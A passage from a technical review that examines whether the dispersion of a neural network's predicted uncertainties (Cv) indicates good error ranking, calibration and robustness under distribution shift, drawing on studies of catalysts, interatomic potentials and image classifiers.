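The set of σ values with the highest Cv (first row) ranks errors worst, by a wide margin, and its ENCE was about 60 times that of the ensemble's epistemic σ. Cv looks like a fair guide only in the other rows, where the four sets with a Cv between 0.67 and 0.74 all rank errors better than the four between 0.45 and 0.51.

Even the pattern in the other eight rows may be due more to the method than to dispersion, since all four of the better sets come from ensembles or bootstrapping. The aleatoric σ values from dropout and from the ensemble have almost the same Cv, but their ranking gaps are 31.6 and 20.8.

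### Trained networks with random uncertainties

Levi and colleagues tested what happens when σ contains no information. They generated 50,000 artificial examples, each with an input x between 0.1 and 1 and a true value drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal x. The correct σ is therefore x. They trained a network to predict the true values but drew each σ at random from between 1 and 10. They then recalibrated these random values on 6,000 further examples with the method of Kuleshov and colleagues.

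The random σ values were now almost perfectly calibrated under the interval-based definition, but sorting them into bins and comparing σ with the error in each bin immediately showed that they were miscalibrated.

Levi and colleagues do not report Cv for this experiment, but it can be calculated from the set-up. The correct σ values are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and the random ones from 1 to 10. The second range is the first multiplied by ten, so both have a Cv of 0.47, and the recalibration does not change it. Cv therefore cannot distinguish the correct uncertainties from the random ones.

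The binned comparison does separate the learned σ values from the random ones. If the random values were rescaled to minimize the log loss, they would range from about 0.19 to 1.92, while the root-mean-square error would be about 0.61 in every bin, giving an ENCE of roughly 52%. When Levi and colleagues trained the network to learn σ, it recovered the correct values almost exactly. Yet after interval-based recalibration, the interval plots for the learned and random σ looked nearly the same.

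They repeated the experiment on the road-scene network, taking σ from an added output branch with random, untrained weights, and got a similar result. After interval-based recalibration, the σ for horizontal position looked almost perfectly calibrated, but the binned comparison showed the problem on all four outputs. Multiplying σ by a constant did not fix it.

With a trained branch, the typical error rose steadily with σ on all four outputs, even before recalibration. This result, from a validation set of about 37,000 objects, is good evidence for the first premise in a real network. However, it came from comparing σ with the errors and did not use Cv. In the later journal version, Levi and colleagues say their way of evaluating σ still needs testing on other tasks.

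### The most dispersed method on a catalyst benchmark

Gruich and colleagues counted a high Cv in a method's favour. They compared three methods on catalyst data, one of which was an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a different part of the data. They scored each method, then multiplied its σ values by the constant that gave the smallest miscalibration area and scored it again.

One of their measures was the interval score, which adds the width of a predicted interval to a penalty if the true value falls outside it, so a lower score is better. They averaged it over intervals meant to contain from 1% to 99% of the true values.

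| | Ensemble | Dropout | Evidential regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cv, before and after rescaling | 0.786 | 0.779 | 2.13 |
| Miscalibration area before | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Interval score before | 5.307 | 4.131 | 3.901 |
| Rescaling factor | 6.07 | 2.33 | 4.84 |
| Interval score after | 2.907 | 3.472 | 3.550 |
| Root mean square of σ after (eV) | 1.02 | 1.08 | 3.77 |

Rescaling reversed the methods' ranking by interval score without changing their Cv. Before rescaling, evidential regression had both the highest Cv and the best interval score, which seems to support the preference for dispersion. Afterward, it had the worst interval score, while the ensemble, with little more than a third of its Cv, had the best score and the smallest miscalibration area.

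A few very large σ values account for much of this. The mean σ before rescaling, calculated from the root mean square and Cv, was 0.33 eV for evidential regression and 0.37 eV for dropout. Yet the root mean square was 68% larger for evidential regression, at 0.780 eV against 0.463 eV, because squaring gives the largest values more weight.

Very few such values are needed to produce a high Cv. Suppose σ is 1 for 99% of inputs and 30 for the remaining 1%. That 1% raises Cv from zero to 2.24, slightly above the value for evidential regression, even though σ is identical for all the other inputs.

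Rescaling made the enormous values almost five times larger. The root mean square of the evidential σ rose to 3.77 eV, about six times the mean absolute error of 0.630 eV. For normal distributions, the average interval width then contributes about 2.5 of the evidential score's 3.55 points, compared with 1.3 of the ensemble's 2.91.

An enormous σ may still be useful if the prediction is badly wrong. Gruich and colleagues point out that such outliers could identify materials worth calculating more accurately and adding to the training data. When they grouped the results by chemical element, σ and the error appeared to rise together. So the evidential σ contained information, but less than its Cv suggested.

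In evidential regression, the spread of σ also depended on the weight the user gave to a training term that inflates σ where errors are large. As Gruich and colleagues raised the weight, the upper part of the σ distribution stretched out, while about half of the values stayed low. The mean absolute error changed by less than half a percent, so a user could change the spread of σ considerably with little effect on accuracy.

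The smallest σ values, which users rely on when accepting predictions, also had problems. Gruich and colleagues screened 609 combinations of hydrogen and a catalyst surface, keeping those with a predicted binding energy within 0.1 eV of zero and a σ of at most 0.05 eV. With the rescaled evidential σ, 15 passed. If the σ values had been correct and the errors normally distributed, nearly all 15 true values would have been within three σ of the prediction, but only six were. Fifteen cases is a small sample, and the rule selects extreme values of σ, which are likely to include more mistakes. Still, Gruich and colleagues said they wanted high dispersion so that they could sort materials by rules of this kind.

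They nevertheless recommend evidential regression, partly for its dispersion and partly for its speed, adjustable σ and slightly better accuracy. The last three are reasonable grounds, but dispersion is a weak one because, after rescaling, the ensemble did better on both measures that compare σ with the errors.

None of this is evidence about distribution shift, because the test set contained no shifted data. *Few-Shot Ensemble Learning for Catalysis and Application to Trimetallics for Oxygen Reduction* (2026) does report that ensembles gave a higher average σ on an unfamiliar class of catalysts, but this doesn't show that the σ values were more dispersed.

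### Heavy tails and unreliable calibration scores

Extreme σ values also make calibration harder to measure. Pernot (2024) found this in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* when he compared two tests of average calibration. The first compares the overall size of σ with that of the errors, and the second checks whether the squared ratios of error to σ average 1. Both tests follow from the same assumption about how errors relate to σ, so they should agree.

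He applied them to nine published datasets from chemistry and materials science, in which researchers had already calibrated the σ values. The tests gave opposite results on five of the nine. They agreed on only 14 of 33 further datasets.

In one of the nine, the set of molecular energies from his earlier work, the mean squared ratio was again close to 1, but the root-mean-square error was 26% larger than the root mean square of σ, with a confidence interval of about 0.1% to 68%.

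The tests disagree because a very large σ affects them differently. The first test averages the squared σ values, so a very large one can dominate the result. The second test divides by σ, so a very large value produces a small ratio and has little influence. Pernot checked this explanation by gradually removing the largest σ values. In several datasets, removing the top 1% to 4% strongly affected the first test, and removing 5% brought the two tests' results much closer together in three of the five disputed cases. In the other two, the errors had heavy tails, and he could not determine whether the σ values were calibrated.

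He also simulated datasets of 5,000 points that were calibrated by construction. A sound test with a 95% confidence interval should accept 95% of them. With the heaviest-tailed σ values, the first test accepted fewer than 80%, while the second still accepted about 95%. With heavy-tailed errors, both tests' acceptance rates could fall to around 65%.

ENCE makes the same comparison as the first test, but within bins. Sorting by σ confines the extreme σ values to a few bins but doesn't address heavy tails in the errors, so Pernot expects ENCE to be unreliable on such data too. Because outliers distort Cv, he measures the tails with a statistic based on the gap between the mean and the median.

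This is a difficulty even for the weak form of the claim, that the more dispersed of two models is preferable only if their calibration is comparable. A few enormous values of σ give a model a high Cv and also make its calibration hard to establish. Evidential regression on the catalyst data is an example. After rescaling, its miscalibration area was close to that of dropout, but the root mean square of its σ was three and a half times as large.

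## Whether predicted uncertainty rises on shifted inputs

A σ that tracks errors well on familiar data may not rise when the inputs shift. The responsive model in the worked example doubled its σ by assumption. A real network needs some mechanism that raises σ on unfamiliar inputs, and the usual methods provide one only indirectly.

### Why ensemble members disagree, and why they may not

The members of a deep ensemble can disagree on inputs outside the training data because many different settings of a network's weights fit that data about equally well. But the method does not compare a new input with the training set. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, σ reveals an unfamiliar input only if the members make different predictions for it, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

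A simple identity shows what disagreement leaves out. Suppose M members make predictions f₁ to f_M for an input whose true value is y, and let f̄ be their mean and σ² their variance. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\sigma^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared error of a single member. Any error that all the members share goes into the first term on the right and does not affect σ. If the members' errors were independent and averaged zero, the error of f̄ would typically be about σ/√(M − 1), so σ would, if anything, overestimate that error. When the ensemble's error is many times σ, its members must share most of their error.

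In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2022) studied interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from the atoms' positions. Their simplest system was a pair of atoms whose energy follows a known formula. They trained eight networks on the energy at ten distances, roughly between 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres. Outside that range, all eight departed from the true curve in much the same way, so the disagreement among them understated their error.

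The direction of the shared error depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. At large distances, the networks predicted too low an energy with two common S-shaped functions and too high an energy with two others, including the popular ReLU. Kahle and Zipoli suspect that the networks that predicted too high an energy continue the slope of the nearest training points.

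That is plausible for ReLU networks, because they are piecewise linear and their outermost pieces extend indefinitely. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same failure in an ensemble fitted to the curve r⁻². Beyond the radii in the training data, every member extrapolated in a straight line in the same direction, so the members agreed closely while their error reached 2.42. An ensemble with built-in rotational symmetry stayed accurate at unseen angles, but at unseen radii its error was 4.88 and the disagreement among its members was still unreliable.

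Ensemble members may also share part of the network. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies three networks that predict how a simulated environment will change. Its explanation of their disagreement depends on all three using the same frozen encoder, the part that turns raw inputs into features. If an encoder turns a strange input into familiar features, every member receives those features. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that even fully separate members, with different weights, computed nearly the same function. Under a shift that increased the errors, ensembling improved the log loss by less than 3%.

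The problem also arises in theory. Suppose the data do not determine whether the probability of some outcome is ε or 1 − ε. In an ideal ensemble, half the members would predict each value, and their disagreement would reflect the missing knowledge. But *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that training can push every member to the same compromise between the two values, which minimizes the log loss and removes the disagreement. In another setting, closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, the networks fit one fixed dataset exactly. Their disagreement is then noise left over from the starting weights, and its size depends on a setting of the optimization. These results do not rule out that disagreement rises under shift, but they show that its size may have little to do with how much the model has failed to learn.

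Kahle and Zipoli restored some of the missing disagreement by giving each unit a randomly chosen activation function. The networks then diverged much more at large distances, but at short distances they still shared a bias towards slopes that were too shallow. Sampling 100 sets of weights from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the data, worked better. σ rose sharply on both sides of the training range and moderately in a thinly covered part of its interior. However, this sampling takes a lot of computation, and they tried it only on the two-atom system.

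### Why a learned noise estimate has no guarantee elsewhere

Training gives a mean-variance network even less basis for raising σ on shifted inputs. The log loss fits σ to the errors on training inputs only. On other inputs, σ is an extrapolation, like the prediction itself, and can rise, stay flat or fall. If the noise in the data follows a trend that continues into the shifted region, the network may extrapolate it correctly, but the loss does not train the network to raise σ when an input is unfamiliar.

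Evidential regression has the same weakness, because its epistemic term also comes from learned outputs, which training constrains only where there are data.

A learned noise estimate can also hide a model's bias. In an experiment with almost noiseless synthetic data, *Position* (2025) found that a deep ensemble estimated substantial aleatoric uncertainty and little epistemic uncertainty where its predictions were systematically wrong. The variance output had learned the bias as noise. The total σ may therefore look about right on familiar data, but if a shift increases the bias, the variance output has not been trained on the larger errors.

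### Stretched and compressed carbon

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of whether an ensemble's predicted uncertainty rises on shifted inputs, in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. Their dataset contained 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite, and single and double layers of graphene, with energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations. Most of the arrangements came from simulations of thermal motion at 300 to 900 K, and some were of single-layer graphene under strains of up to 3%. The team trained its networks on 90% of the data.

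They built four ensembles of 100 members each:

- Random initialization: 100 networks with different starting weights.
- Bootstrap: 100 networks, each trained on its own resample of the data.
- Dropout: one network with a different 10% or so of its units switched off for each member.
- Snapshot: 100 copies of one network, saved at intervals of 100 passes through the data after the training loss had levelled off.

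On held-out data similar to the training data, they performed about equally well. Their root-mean-square energy errors were between 6 and 9 millielectronvolts per atom, and their average σ was about the same size as their average error, although the bootstrap ensemble was often overconfident, particularly in its force predictions.

To create a shift, Kurniawan and colleagues stretched and compressed crystals of diamond, graphene and graphite and compared the predicted energies with the quantum-mechanical ones. They changed the lattice parameter, the distance at which the crystal's pattern repeats, by up to 10% in each direction, and later by up to 20% for graphene and graphite. σ rose modestly at first as the models left the range of their training data, but more slowly than the error. Further out, σ levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. They found this pattern with all four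 ensembles and all three materials, though in graphene and graphite it appeared only beyond 10%.

Diamond was the worst case. Most of the correct energies fell more than one σ from the prediction, but only about a third would if the σ values were correct and the errors normally distributed. Under stretching, the predicted energy flattened when it should have risen. Diamond was in the training data, but the atomic surroundings in the strained crystals hardly overlapped with those in the training set, so a shift can be severe even for a material the model was trained on.

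On familiar data, the bootstrap ensemble had the strongest correlation between σ and the error, yet its σ levelled off or fell under large strains like the others. A model's σ can therefore track its error on familiar data without rising on shifted inputs, and the inference from dispersion to robustness requires both. Cv would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't depend on which input has which σ.

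Why σ falls is unclear. The networks used the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Far from the training data, the units might saturate, meaning that their outputs stay near these limits and hardly respond to changes in the input. Kurniawan and colleagues looked at the last layer of the bootstrap networks for graphene. Its outputs were saturated under extreme compression, where σ was low, and more varied under milder compression, where σ was high. But they were also saturated near the crystal's normal spacing, well inside the training range. Saturation alone would also explain a plateau in σ better than a fall, because networks whose outputs have become constant can still disagree with one another.

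SchNet, a graph neural network trained on the same data, was also overconfident outside its training range, and in some cases its σ levelled off. Raising the dropout rate increased the uncertainty for stretched diamond but barely changed σ or the error for compressed diamond. At a dropout rate of 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

### An earlier sign of shared bias

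Kahle and Zipoli had already seen large shared errors in realistic materials. They trained eight potentials on an aluminium surface at temperatures up to 1,000 K and tested them at up to 1,500 K. For water and benzene, they trained on the lowest-energy arrangements and tested on higher-energy ones.

| System | Multiple of σ that covered 90% of errors |
|---|---|
| Aluminium | 14 |
| Water | 7.7 |
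| Benzene | 1.4 |

If the σ values were correct and the errors normally distributed, the multiple would be about 1.6. The multiple for benzene is close to that, and the other two are far higher. In aluminium the error was generally about ten times σ, so by the identity above, the whole ensemble shared around 99% of a typical member's squared error.

σ was not entirely uninformative. In water, picking arrangements with a large σ gave a higher share of large errors than picking at random. In aluminium at 1,500 K, the gain over random picking was marginal. The better result for benzene may be due to the molecule or to the network, since Kahle and Zipoli used a different architecture for it.

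### Sparse data and five kinds of network

Inputs of a kind that was rare in the training data pose a milder difficulty than inputs outside it. In *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared five types of network on held-out examples of common and rare kinds. One was an ordinary network, whose ten best versions formed a deep ensemble. Another used Monte Carlo dropout. A mean-variance network and a mixture density network, which predicts a blend of several normal distributions, each learned a noise estimate. The fifth was a Bayesian network that combined a learned noise estimate with variation in its weights.

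They screened 16,250 networks across two datasets. The first covered six elements (copper, germanium, lithium, molybdenum, nickel and silicon) in roughly equal amounts. The second contained 6,066 carbon structures in 17 categories of very unequal size. Disordered bulk carbon dominated, while liquid carbon, graphene and pairs of atoms were rare.

For the six elements, the deep ensemble's σ tended to be smaller than the force errors, and dropout's σ was larger. The two learned noise estimates were close to the errors but tended to be slightly larger. That slight excess may not be a fault, because Wimer and colleagues compared σ directly with the absolute error, which averages only 0.80σ for normally distributed errors even when σ is exactly right. For the same reason, the ensemble's σ was further below its correct value than the comparison suggests.

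On carbon, the learned noise estimates tended to be much larger than the errors in the rare categories, especially for liquid carbon. The ensemble's estimates were still usually too small, but by less. The ensemble had the lowest calibration error for forces in every category except the two best represented. Over the full carbon dataset, the single-pass methods had three to five times the ensemble's calibration error.

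The category averages for the mixture density network suggest that its learned noise estimate, σ, was mostly too large because it did not fall with the error, not because it rose where data were scarce. It was high in three categories where errors were also high, and two of these were the best represented of all. In the other categories, errors were small and varied somewhat, but σ stayed nearly constant. Scarcity did not reliably mean larger errors either, since disordered bulk carbon was both the most common category and one of the hardest.

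### Ensembles that did respond

In some ensembles, predicted uncertainty rises much more. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, trained three networks from different starting weights on 30,000 structures from a broad materials dataset. When they compressed or stretched crystals of several elements, the spread of the three predicted energies rose at least tenfold, which was their criterion for detecting the change.

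The rank correlation between the ensemble's σ and the force error was 0.85 on a separate dataset unlike the training data, compared with 0.72 on data similar to it. Part of that increase may come from a wider range of errors, which makes ranking easier. Still, the result shows that σ from three networks with the same architecture can be a useful indicator of error on shifted inputs.

These results are compatible with those for carbon. A tenfold rise shows that σ responds at some point, but not that it grows as fast as the error or would keep rising under still larger strains. The training data were also far more varied than those for carbon.

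Lysogorskiy and colleagues focused mainly on a signal that takes less computation and does compare new inputs with the training data. They group the training atoms of each element into clusters according to the network's internal features, then measure how far a new atom lies from its nearest cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape. This distance gives a score, with 1 marking the edge of the region covered by the training data. For one of their potentials, trained on molybdenum alloys with at most 25% tungsten, the average score and the errors both rose as the tungsten content increased beyond that limit.

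Distance can also miss some shifts, because it depends on the features used to measure it. With the set of features that ranked force errors best, it did not detect stretching in any of the six elements tested. As neighbouring atoms moved out of range, the features shrank towards zero, which lay inside the familiar region. Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose a different set that ranked errors slightly worse but detected the stretching, although a benchmark that scored only the ranking would have favoured the first set.

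σ can rise with distance from the training data and still not be highest where the errors are largest. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) held back part of the input range from training in a fluid-dynamics problem. The largest errors did not occur at the points furthest from the training data, but for every method except the deep ensemble, σ depended only on that distance. The ensemble tracked the errors better than most of the other methods, but it was overconfident at the border of the training data, where a warning would first be useful.

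### Entropy and softmax variance in classifiers

A classifier has no σ in the sense used so far. For each input it gives a probability, or softmax score, to each possible class, and the scores add up to 1. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, looked for a summary of these scores that would rise under shift. One candidate was their entropy,

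$$h(x)=-\sum_{y}p_y\log p_y ,$$

where p_y is the score for class y. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal scores. Across a range of shifted image datasets, higher average entropy went with a lower average score for the true class.

The variance of the softmax scores behaved the other way and usually fell under shift. Kasa and colleagues call this perhaps surprising, and take it to mean that variance wrongly presents the classifier as less uncertain. There is a simpler reading if the variance is taken across the classes for one input. With k classes the mean score is always 1/k, so

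$$\text{variance}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_y p_y^2-\frac{1}{k^2}.$$

The variance of a classifier's scores across classes is largest when one class has all the probability. With four classes, scores of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 have a variance of 0.15 and an entropy of 0.40, while four equal scores have a variance of 0 and an entropy of 1.39. The variance should therefore fall as a classifier becomes less confident, and this reversed direction is the only reason it is a poor measure of uncertainty.

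Kasa and colleagues used entropy to correct prediction sets. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. The user uses labelled calibration data to choose a threshold τ so that the set of classes scoring at least τ contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Under shift the true class tends to score lower, so the set leaves it out too often.

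Their remedy needs no new labels. They compute the entropy of every shifted test input, take the 90th percentile u, and include a class y whenever

$$p_y\cdot\max(1,u)\ge\tau .$$

A higher u lets in more classes. A stronger version uses u² instead of u. The table gives their results for this version with a standard image classifier and a target of 90%.

| Test images | Coverage, fixed threshold | Coverage, entropy-adjusted | Average set size, before and after |
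|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs resembling the training set | 81% | 91% | 2.5 → 7.6 |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 50% | 72% | 3.4 → 23.3 |
| Photographs chosen because a similar classifier got them wrong | 3% | 27% | 3.4 → 15.1 |

Entropy therefore rose under all three shifts, but it rose too little under the harder two. It also rose too little under artificial corruption. For the most severe change in contrast, the adjustment raised coverage from 9% to 60%. Kasa and colleagues raised it to 87% by also updating the classifier on the unlabelled images. On satellite images, where coverage had fallen only to 87%, the adjustment overshot to 96%.

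The size of the adjustment follows a rule of thumb. Measuring entropy in bits instead of natural units would multiply the entropy value by 1.44 and enlarge the sets, even though the classifier stayed the same. The adjustment also applies one factor to the whole test set, so it depends on the general level of uncertainty, not on how much uncertainty varies between inputs.

### A prior that depends on the new input

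One can try to design a network so that its predicted uncertainty rises on shifted inputs. In a Bayesian neural network, a prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before seeing the data, and the data update it to a posterior. Normally neither distribution depends on the input for which the user wants a prediction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* proposes a prior that does depend on that input.

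For a yes-or-no outcome, the mechanism is fairly easy to see. Let pᵢ be the probability of "yes" that a given set of weights assigns to training input i, and p* the probability it assigns to the new input. The prior for those weights is proportional to

$$p^*(1-p^*)\prod_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

Each factor is largest when the probability is one half, so the prior favours uncertain predictions. The known outcomes can override it on the training inputs. They also largely determine p* when the new input resembles those inputs, so the extra factor has little effect. When the new input is unlike them, the outcomes do not counteract the extra factor, and weights that give a confident prediction become less plausible.

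An ordinary posterior can also produce a rise in uncertainty, as Kahle and Zipoli's sampling did for two atoms. The adaptive prior adds a direct push toward higher uncertainty. The method learns how to respond without seeing shifted data by training on many small random subsamples of the training set, some of which differ from the whole by chance. A proof guarantees that, with enough subsamples, at least one will come close to the shifted distribution, but its main form assumes that the shifted inputs fall in regions the training data already cover. This assumption fits a change in the mix of inputs better than the arrival of a new kind of input.

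On synthetic data, the adaptive prior did well against three other methods designed to account for distance from the training data. In one test, training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1, with noise that grew with the input. The adaptive prior had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, against 0.081 to 0.488 for the others, and was the only method whose σ had the right shape. In another test, the training data had no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. Its σ was correctly higher in the gap and lower at the edges, and its calibration error was 0.011, against 0.018 for the next best method.

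In both tests, though, the outcomes were noisier in the unseen region. In the second, the true probability is one half in the middle of the gap, so even a model that interpolated perfectly and took no account of the missing data would be most uncertain there. The tests show that σ took the right shape, but not whether it was responding to unfamiliar inputs or estimating noise well. For real photographs and tabular data, the reported gains are in accuracy and prediction error, which do not show whether σ rose.

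### Which estimators respond to which shifts

| Estimator | Shift | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Four ensembles for carbon (Kurniawan and colleagues) | Strain just beyond the training data | Rose, but more slowly than the error |
| The same four ensembles | Extreme strain | Levelled off or fell |
| Three-member ensemble with broad training data (Lysogorskiy and colleagues) | Compression and stretching | Rose at least tenfold |
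| Learned noise estimate (Wimer and colleagues) | Rare kinds of carbon | Stayed nearly constant in most categories |
| Distance from training features (Lysogorskiy and colleagues) | Stretching | Rose or failed to rise, depending on the features |
| Softmax entropy (Kasa and colleagues) | New, restyled and corrupted images | Rose, but too little for severe shifts |
| Sampled Bayesian weights (Kahle and Zipoli) | Two atoms outside the training range | Rose on both sides |
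| Adaptive prior | Unseen ranges of synthetic data | Rose where the noise was also greater |

The second premise, that predicted uncertainty rises on shifted inputs, therefore holds often enough to be useful for moderate shifts, mainly for estimators that measure disagreement among predictions or distance from the training data. It doesn't hold for every network that outputs a σ, so a low σ far from the training data is weak evidence of safety.

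None of these studies tested whether predicted uncertainty rises more on shifted inputs for models with a higher Cv. One result from Scalia and colleagues indirectly suggests a link: the epistemic σ values, which can respond to unfamiliar inputs, were more dispersed than the aleatoric ones. But the method with the most dispersed σ values on the catalyst benchmark was evidential regression, whose σ comes entirely from learned outputs. A direct test would measure Cv on familiar data for many models, then check whether it predicts how much each model's average σ rises, relative to its error, as the shift grows.

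## Whether uncertainties stay dependable under shift

The third premise holds only if σ rises by about the right amount on shifted inputs and the worse predictions still get the larger σ values. A model can meet one condition without meeting the other.

### How ranking can survive when calibration fails

Suppose a model assigns σ values of 1, 2 and 3 to three predictions, and on familiar data their typical errors are also 1, 2 and 3. A shift then triples the typical errors to 3, 6 and 9 but leaves σ unchanged. The model is now badly overconfident, because every σ is a third of what it should be. It still ranks its errors as well as before, because the chance of putting two errors in the wrong order depends only on the ratio of their true spreads, which tripling both doesn't change. Anyone with some labelled examples of the new data could correct the overconfidence by multiplying every σ by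 3.

A shift can also add a new source of error that affects all inputs equally. Suppose two inputs have errors with spreads of 1 and 3, and the shift adds an independent error with a spread of 4. Because the variances add, the spreads become √17, or about 4.1, and 5. The chance that the input with the smaller σ has the larger error rises from 20% to 44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Multiplying σ by a constant can restore average calibration here, but it doesn't improve the ranking because it leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

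A correction can also change *calibration* without changing how well the uncertainties rank errors. Temperature scaling, the standard correction for classifiers, divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* applies it to a model that marks the blood vessels in photographs of the retina. With Monte Carlo dropout, the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.035 to 0.043, so calibration got slightly worse. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen misclassified pixel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, was 0.722 both before and after.

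### Molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds

Scalia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the strong form of the claim. They measured Cv and also tested their methods on molecules whose scaffolds were missing from the training set. Both the random and the scaffold split used 80% of the molecules for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The scaffold split raised the mean absolute error from 0.97 to 1.49 kcal/mol for dropout (54%) and from 0.89 to 1.43 kcal/mol for bootstrapping (61%), close to the ensemble's 64% increase.

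The table lists their nine sets of σ values in order of Cv on familiar molecules. A smaller ENCE, a smaller ranking gap and a larger error drop are better.

| σ | Cv, familiar | Cv, new scaffolds | ENCE, familiar | ENCE, new scaffolds | Ranking gap, new scaffolds | Error drop, new scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, epistemic | 0.97 | 1.63 | 4,001.6 | 13,936.2 | 73.4 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.74 | 0.65 | 64.7 | 78.2 | 34.1 | 3.02 |
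| Bootstrapping, epistemic | 0.74 | 0.81 | 30.5 | 65.1 | 36.3 | 2.91 |
| Bootstrapping, total | 0.71 | 0.79 | 24.8 | 50.9 | 35.8 | 2.86 |
| Ensemble, total | 0.67 | 0.65 | 34.0 | 61.2 | 33.4 | 2.88 |
| Ensemble, aleatoric | 0.51 | 0.84 | 291.4 | 480.4 | 38.7 | 2.02 |
| Dropout, aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.76 | 416.5 | 707.5 | 52.3 | 1.67 |
| Dropout, total | 0.49 | 0.75 | 394.7 | 687.2 | 52.9 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrapping, aleatoric | 0.45 | 0.71 | 554.6 | 429.9 | 40.1 | 3.18 |

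Calibration, as measured by ENCE, worsened for eight of the nine sets, and the ninth had been poorly calibrated before the shift. Interval-based calibration of the total σ also worsened. At the worst probability level, the gap between the expected and observed share of true values within the interval grew from 6 to 13 percentage points for the ensemble, from 4 to 11 for bootstrapping and from 48 to 64 for dropout. The σ values were generally too small because the errors had grown more than σ had.

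Scalia and colleagues conclude that ranking suffered much less, since the ranking gap grew roughly in proportion to the errors. This holds on average, but for the ensemble's total σ the gap grew by 96% and the error by 64%. The most confident predictions fared worse. The error drop, which is the overall error divided by the error on the most confident percentile, fell for every set in their own figures, although their discussion says it was larger on the new scaffolds. For the ensemble's total σ it fell from 7.40 to 2.88. This implies that the error on the most confident percentile rose from 0.10 to 0.42 kcal/mol, to about four times its earlier value, while the average error rose to 1.6 times its earlier value.

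A higher Cv on familiar molecules predicted better calibration on new scaffolds for the total σ, but not for the epistemic σ. For the total σ, bootstrapping had the highest Cv and the lowest ENCE, the ensemble came second on both, and dropout had the lowest Cv and the highest ENCE. For the epistemic σ, dropout had by far the highest Cv but was worst on every measure.

Across all nine sets, familiar Cv has a rank correlation of −0.14 with ENCE on new scaffolds and −0.22 with the ranking gap. Negative values favour the claim, but these are weak. Leaving out dropout's epistemic σ strengthens them to −0.63 and −0.74. That would be respectable support if the sets were independent, but they are not, because they come from three methods and each total σ combines the other two σs. Against the claim, sets with a higher Cv tended to have a larger proportional increase in ENCE (rank correlation 0.64),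 partly because several of them started out well calibrated and had more room to get worse.

The experiment is also limited as a test of Cv because the two splits have different training sets, so Scalia and colleagues had to train separate networks for each. Their results compare methods rather than follow one trained network from familiar molecules to unfamiliar ones. Correlating the Cv of many models on ordinary test data with their later performance under shift would settle the matter, but none of the studies cited here reports this test.

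Bootstrapping's lead in calibration shrank under shift. Its miscalibration area was less than half the ensemble's on familiar molecules (1.69 against 3.62) but only slightly smaller on new scaffolds (7.50 against 8.10).

### Calibration of image classifiers

In the same year, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found the same weakness on a much larger scale. They compared methods on image, text and advertising data, making the test data progressively less like the training data. The photographs came from the standard collections CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of larger ones. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring or adding noise, at five levels of intensity.

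The table gives the ECE of four of the methods over all these distortions. The upper quartile is the ECE that a method exceeded on the worst quarter of the distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
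| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout and the ensemble were almost tied at the median, with temperature scaling not far behind. The ensemble's advantage appeared on the worst distortions. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong shift, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

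Temperature scaling can calibrate a network well on familiar data but poorly under shift, because its constant corrects the network's overconfidence on held-out data, and a shift changes how much correction the network needs. Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift in advertising data by randomly replacing categorical values such as an advertiser's code. On this data, calibration was worse with temperature scaling than without it, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097.

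"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" found that uncertainty estimates got worse with increasing shift for every method tested, and that better accuracy and calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean better calibration on shifted data. In one experiment, on handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the network's weights had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images, but by far the best probability scores once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. Anyone choosing a method by its ordinary test accuracy would have rejected it. These results are discouraging for Cv, which does not take the network's errors into account as calibration scores do.

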